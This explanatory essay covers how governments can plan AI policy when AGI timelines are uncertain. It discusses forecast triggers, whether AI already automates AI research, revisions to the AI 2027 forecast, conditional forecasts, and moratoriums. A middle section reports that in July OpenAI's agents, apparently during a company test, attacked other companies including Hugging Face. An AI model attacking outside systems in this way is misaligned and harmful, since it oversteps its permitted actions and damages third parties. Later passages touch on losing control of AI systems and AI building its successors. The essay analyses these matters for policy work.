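The review recommends deciding what kind of evidence to wait for before adopting each policy. Governments need people who understand AI, the ability to test it, ways to track its progress and forums for negotiating with other countries, whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. The review also recommends continuing to support research regardless of the forecasts, because programmes take years to mature and stopping and starting them is expensive.

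For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend acting when a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, without waiting for people to use it widely. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so evaluators need access before release. The review also advises security officials to plan for the earlier of the plausible dates.

A government can base help for workers on observed job losses and falling wages, but it needs years to legislate and set up better unemployment insurance or retraining. Even this policy, the one best suited to acting on observed outcomes, therefore needs some preparation based on a forecast.

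Other policies make sense only on particular timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements are justified only if advanced AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to employment depends on its being further off. Officials should state these assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in. The review acknowledges that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of its recommended preparations will not be ready, including some that it considers worthwhile on any timeline.

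The review lists AI completing several-week software projects on its own as one trigger for such a reassessment. A later chapter, however, warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it and the right response depends on the circumstances. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and quickly mastered tests meant to challenge them for years, but policy has changed little.

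The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review instead of a fixed action. A government could still ignore the review, as it ignored the examination results, but this would be harder if the law required a named minister to publish a response within, say, 30 days.

### Has AI automated half of AI research?

Another trigger in the RAND review is AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Sarma and colleagues say that if this happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. By late 2026, AI companies had published enough to check whether the trigger had been met, but the result depended on what the companies counted.

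Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote more than half of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI could get a result above or below 50 percent by choosing which tasks to include.

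The share of automated tasks also does not determine how fast research goes. Suppose a project's tasks take 100 days when done one after another. If AI instantly does half the tasks, and that half would have taken 50 days, the project goes twice as fast. If that half would have taken only 10 days, the project goes about 11 percent faster. The trigger fires in both cases. Such differences in task length may be why Google DeepMind reported both that AI wrote most of its code and that its progress had not sped up significantly.

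Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, attributed the faster pace and better performance of its models to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop the next AI. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect.

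The two statements may differ mainly in emphasis. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no big sudden change. The October report likewise attributed one model's unusually high score to computing power and organisational investment. Progress may also have sped up in the weeks between the two statements. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, since Alphabet had recently lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day over fears about its AI spending.

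A government cannot tell from a remark without a number whether a company has crossed a threshold. A more useful trigger would specify the company, the measure and who does the measuring, and would track the pace of progress directly. METR has attempted something like this at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The choice of company matters, because a government watching only Google in October would have seen no reason for a review, even though Anthropic gave a strong one a few weeks later.

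### Forecasts that show what a decision would change

A minister can use the conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend to judge whether a law is worth passing. Suppose she hears that there is a 20 percent chance of a serious AI accident next year, and she has an even chance of getting a testing law through parliament. The forecast is consistent with a 20 percent risk whether or not the law passes, in which case the law is useless. It is also consistent with a 30 percent risk without the law and a 10 percent risk with it, in which case the law removes two thirds of the risk.

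A conditional forecast has to estimate the effect of the action itself. Governments tend to pass AI testing laws when they are already worried, so if forecasters simply compare years with and without such laws, accidents may look more common in the years with them, just as rain is more common on days when people carry umbrellas. A minister considering such a law should ask what would happen if she passed it next month, compared with what would happen in the same circumstances if she didn't.

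The AI Futures Project found a related ambiguity in its own forecasts, which had not made clear whether they allowed for governments slowing AI down. The supplementary material implied that they did, while some of the forecasters were assuming the opposite. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August 2026, states that the project's dates will from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

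This keeps the forecast from being wrong merely because people acted on it. But a government wants to know how much later AI would arrive if it intervened, and this answers only half of that question. The AI Futures Project also changed its model to simulate the leading company's training runs, which lets it estimate the effect of policies that limit computing power. A government could use such an estimate to judge what it would gain from a limit, though the estimate would still depend on the same model of AI progress.

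### Grading AI 2027 and moving the date

An advantage of detailed forecasts is that people can use early outcomes to correct them before the main event. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that AI had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

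They converted the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving at the end of 2027, about 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 33 months become 51, which moves the arrival to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to mid-2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65 percent figure by averaging over categories of prediction; averaging over individual predictions instead gave 75 percent. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. But it had also removed some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores, so part of the increase may come from the change in method.

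The same August review found that one prediction in *AI 2027* was clearly wrong. In the scenario, China's leader merges the country's AI research in mid-2026, but the forecasters thought they would have heard by August if this had happened. Anyone who had planned around a centralised Chinese project had a reason to reconsider.

The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which follows a report in The Guardian, gives the team's new date for superintelligence as 2034. Kokotajlo (2026) announced in April that the dates had moved closer, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than the team expected.

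*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the newest revision, appeared on 10 November. The table uses two of the team's milestones. An AI company with an "automated coder" would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

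| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with median dates somewhat later |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo expects AGI around 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives an even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all the forecasters think 2027 likely, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

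METR's findings at Anthropic were the main cause of the November revision. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the findings imply progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that speed by November. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and had not worked out why the model failed. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

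*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to reach the opposite conclusion. On real work inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which had not released the same detail, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they describe. If so, the date depends most on the company furthest ahead, which favours the earlier forecast.

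In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks they should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace of development, but many waited for an outside group to confirm it.

A funder who acted on each revised forecast would have started long projects in the winter and dropped them in November, and might have finished nothing. Sarma and colleagues consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 unimportant for most purposes compared with the general shift from mid-century towards the near future. That is sensible for a government deciding whether to prepare at all, but the difference matters for a project that takes two years.

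### Policy after the July break-in

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked. METR's investigation in August found that hundreds of agents had taken part. Few forecasts could have changed a company's priorities as quickly as this incident did. The time OpenAI's researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, and OpenAI says growth picked up significantly after it responded to the incident. But the increase began before the incident, which therefore cannot explain all of it.

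In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The suit responds to an outcome, but it is also partly about expectations, because California argues that OpenAI should have acted before the attack. If the state wins, other AI companies will have a stronger reason to act on warnings, as long as they expect to still exist when they would have to pay damages.

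Two US state laws make it easier to learn from AI safety incidents by requiring developers to report them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Both laws also require companies to publish their plans for managing risk, so companies have to anticipate some risks in advance, but neither law requires permission to release a model.

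The MONITOR Act, a bill proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Officials would have to judge from tests and forecasts what the model might do once millions of people could use it.

Incident reports are most valuable if small failures come before large ones, as in the rows of the cost table with frequent warnings. They cannot prevent a disaster that comes without warning. Prior approval might prevent it, but a regulator who blocks a model never sees what would have happened, so cannot easily learn whether the rules are too strict. The hospital that withdrew treatment from patients it expected to die had the same problem. Releasing a model to a small group first would provide some evidence at lower risk than a full release.

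Neither approach fits the July break-in very well, because it happened during a company's own test. Approval at release might have come too late, and a report could only have come after the attack. Preventing it would have required a rule covering testing and internal use, as Amodei's proposed law would.

### Why a successful warning looks like a false one

An engineer warns that a cracked dam has a 40 percent chance of failing next winter. The town spends $5 million on repairs, the dam holds, and residents complain that she wasted their money. But they have learned almost nothing about the accuracy of her warning, because a repaired dam would very probably have held whether the crack was dangerous or harmless. For the same reason, an alarmist could take credit for preventing a disaster that was never going to happen.

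Other dams with the same crack could show whether her estimate of 40 percent was right. If ten towns made no repairs and four of their dams failed, the estimate looks good. If all ten held, it was almost certainly too high, because ten dams that each had a 40 percent chance of failing would all hold only 0.6 percent of the time. The comparison would be misleading if the towns with the worst cracks had repaired them first, since the unrepaired dams would then be the safer ones.

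The engineer could also have given a conditional forecast, such as a 40 percent chance of failure without repairs and 2 percent with them. Residents could then see that she had never predicted that a repaired dam would fail. After the repairs, they can use their own dam to check only the 2 percent estimate, so they still need the comparison to check the 40 percent.

Slower AI progress in 2025 counted against the forecast in *AI 2027* because no government had slowed AI down in response to the scenario. Marcus was therefore entitled to criticize the forecast when Kokotajlo moved his date. If AI companies slow down in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the failure will be much harder to interpret, because critics could call it a second false alarm and the forecasters could say that people had heeded the warning.

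The November forecast at least states its condition. To test it, researchers could compare companies that slowed down with those that did not, though a rival might be behind for other reasons. They could also check whether AI was improving as fast as the forecasters had predicted up to the slowdown. The second test requires forecasters to write down the intermediate steps in advance, as *AI 2027* did.

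### Should anyone plan around a date?

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think forecasters' dates get far too much attention. They think the danger is already close enough to justify a pause, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. They complain that people give up good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones that finish sooner. Observer (2026) similarly calls the date of AGI "the wrong variable to organize around" for business leaders, because today's AI would take more than a decade to spread through companies and job markets even if progress stopped.

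This is good advice for a company retraining its staff, but for other decisions the date matters a great deal. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of trying to build a European alternative to the American companies. There is no point in doing so if transformative AI is two years away, but it could be the most important thing to do if transformative AI is ten years away.

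Ord's median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and has doubled the speed of scientific progress, but he cannot rule out its arrival in nine months. He warns ministers not to treat this uncertainty as permission to choose the date they like best. If some experts expect a volcano to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more, the town below needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. Mowshowitz similarly argues that AI plans should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. A single organisation may not be able to prepare for both early and late arrival, so Ord suggests that different groups specialise in different dates.

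Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. A hospital with good backups can recover its records after a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI carried it out, and its managers can prepare those backups without knowing when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument, citing the essay for the point that a new AI capability may not help attackers much if practical obstacles stand in their way.

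One objection to relying on resilience is that some harms cannot be reversed. Backups would not help a government that had permanently lost control of its AI systems. Resilience also costs money, so somebody still has to judge which attacks are likely enough to prepare for. But a rough forecast is enough for that, and a resilient hospital is useful even if the forecast is wrong.

Lifland and colleagues think there is no time left to wait. They expect companies to build a superhuman AI researcher before they know how to make it safe, and then to use it to build its successors. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it. They therefore want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Somebody who trusts Naam's data more could reply that a pause would impose large costs to prevent something that may be years away, and that warnings like the July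 break-in may continue to arrive in time. In the cost example, the two sides disagree about both p and how often a warning comes first.

### How an expected moratorium could change investment

A moratorium on superintelligence could affect AI before taking effect, because investors would try to predict it. For example, a $10 billion data centre might earn $15 billion if companies could keep training larger models, but only $6 billion if a moratorium limited it to running existing ones. Its owner would build only if the chance of a moratorium was below 56 percent. A credible forecast of 60 percent would stop the project, and many such decisions would slow AI development even if no government ever acted.

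If developers expected a short pause, they might hurry to finish large training runs before it started and stockpile chips to use afterward. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development will resume automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Without a known end date, investors would have less reason to pay for idle chips.

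Ord accepts that a moratorium could still backfire. Computing power might accumulate anyway, and many companies could end up just below the permitted limit, ready to race if the rules changed. But a moratorium that lasted for years might come to seem normal, discourage speculative investment and become easier to maintain. Nobody has tested either possibility. If chips did accumulate, Ord suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential equipment for chip factories, although chip makers might also anticipate this and order the equipment early.
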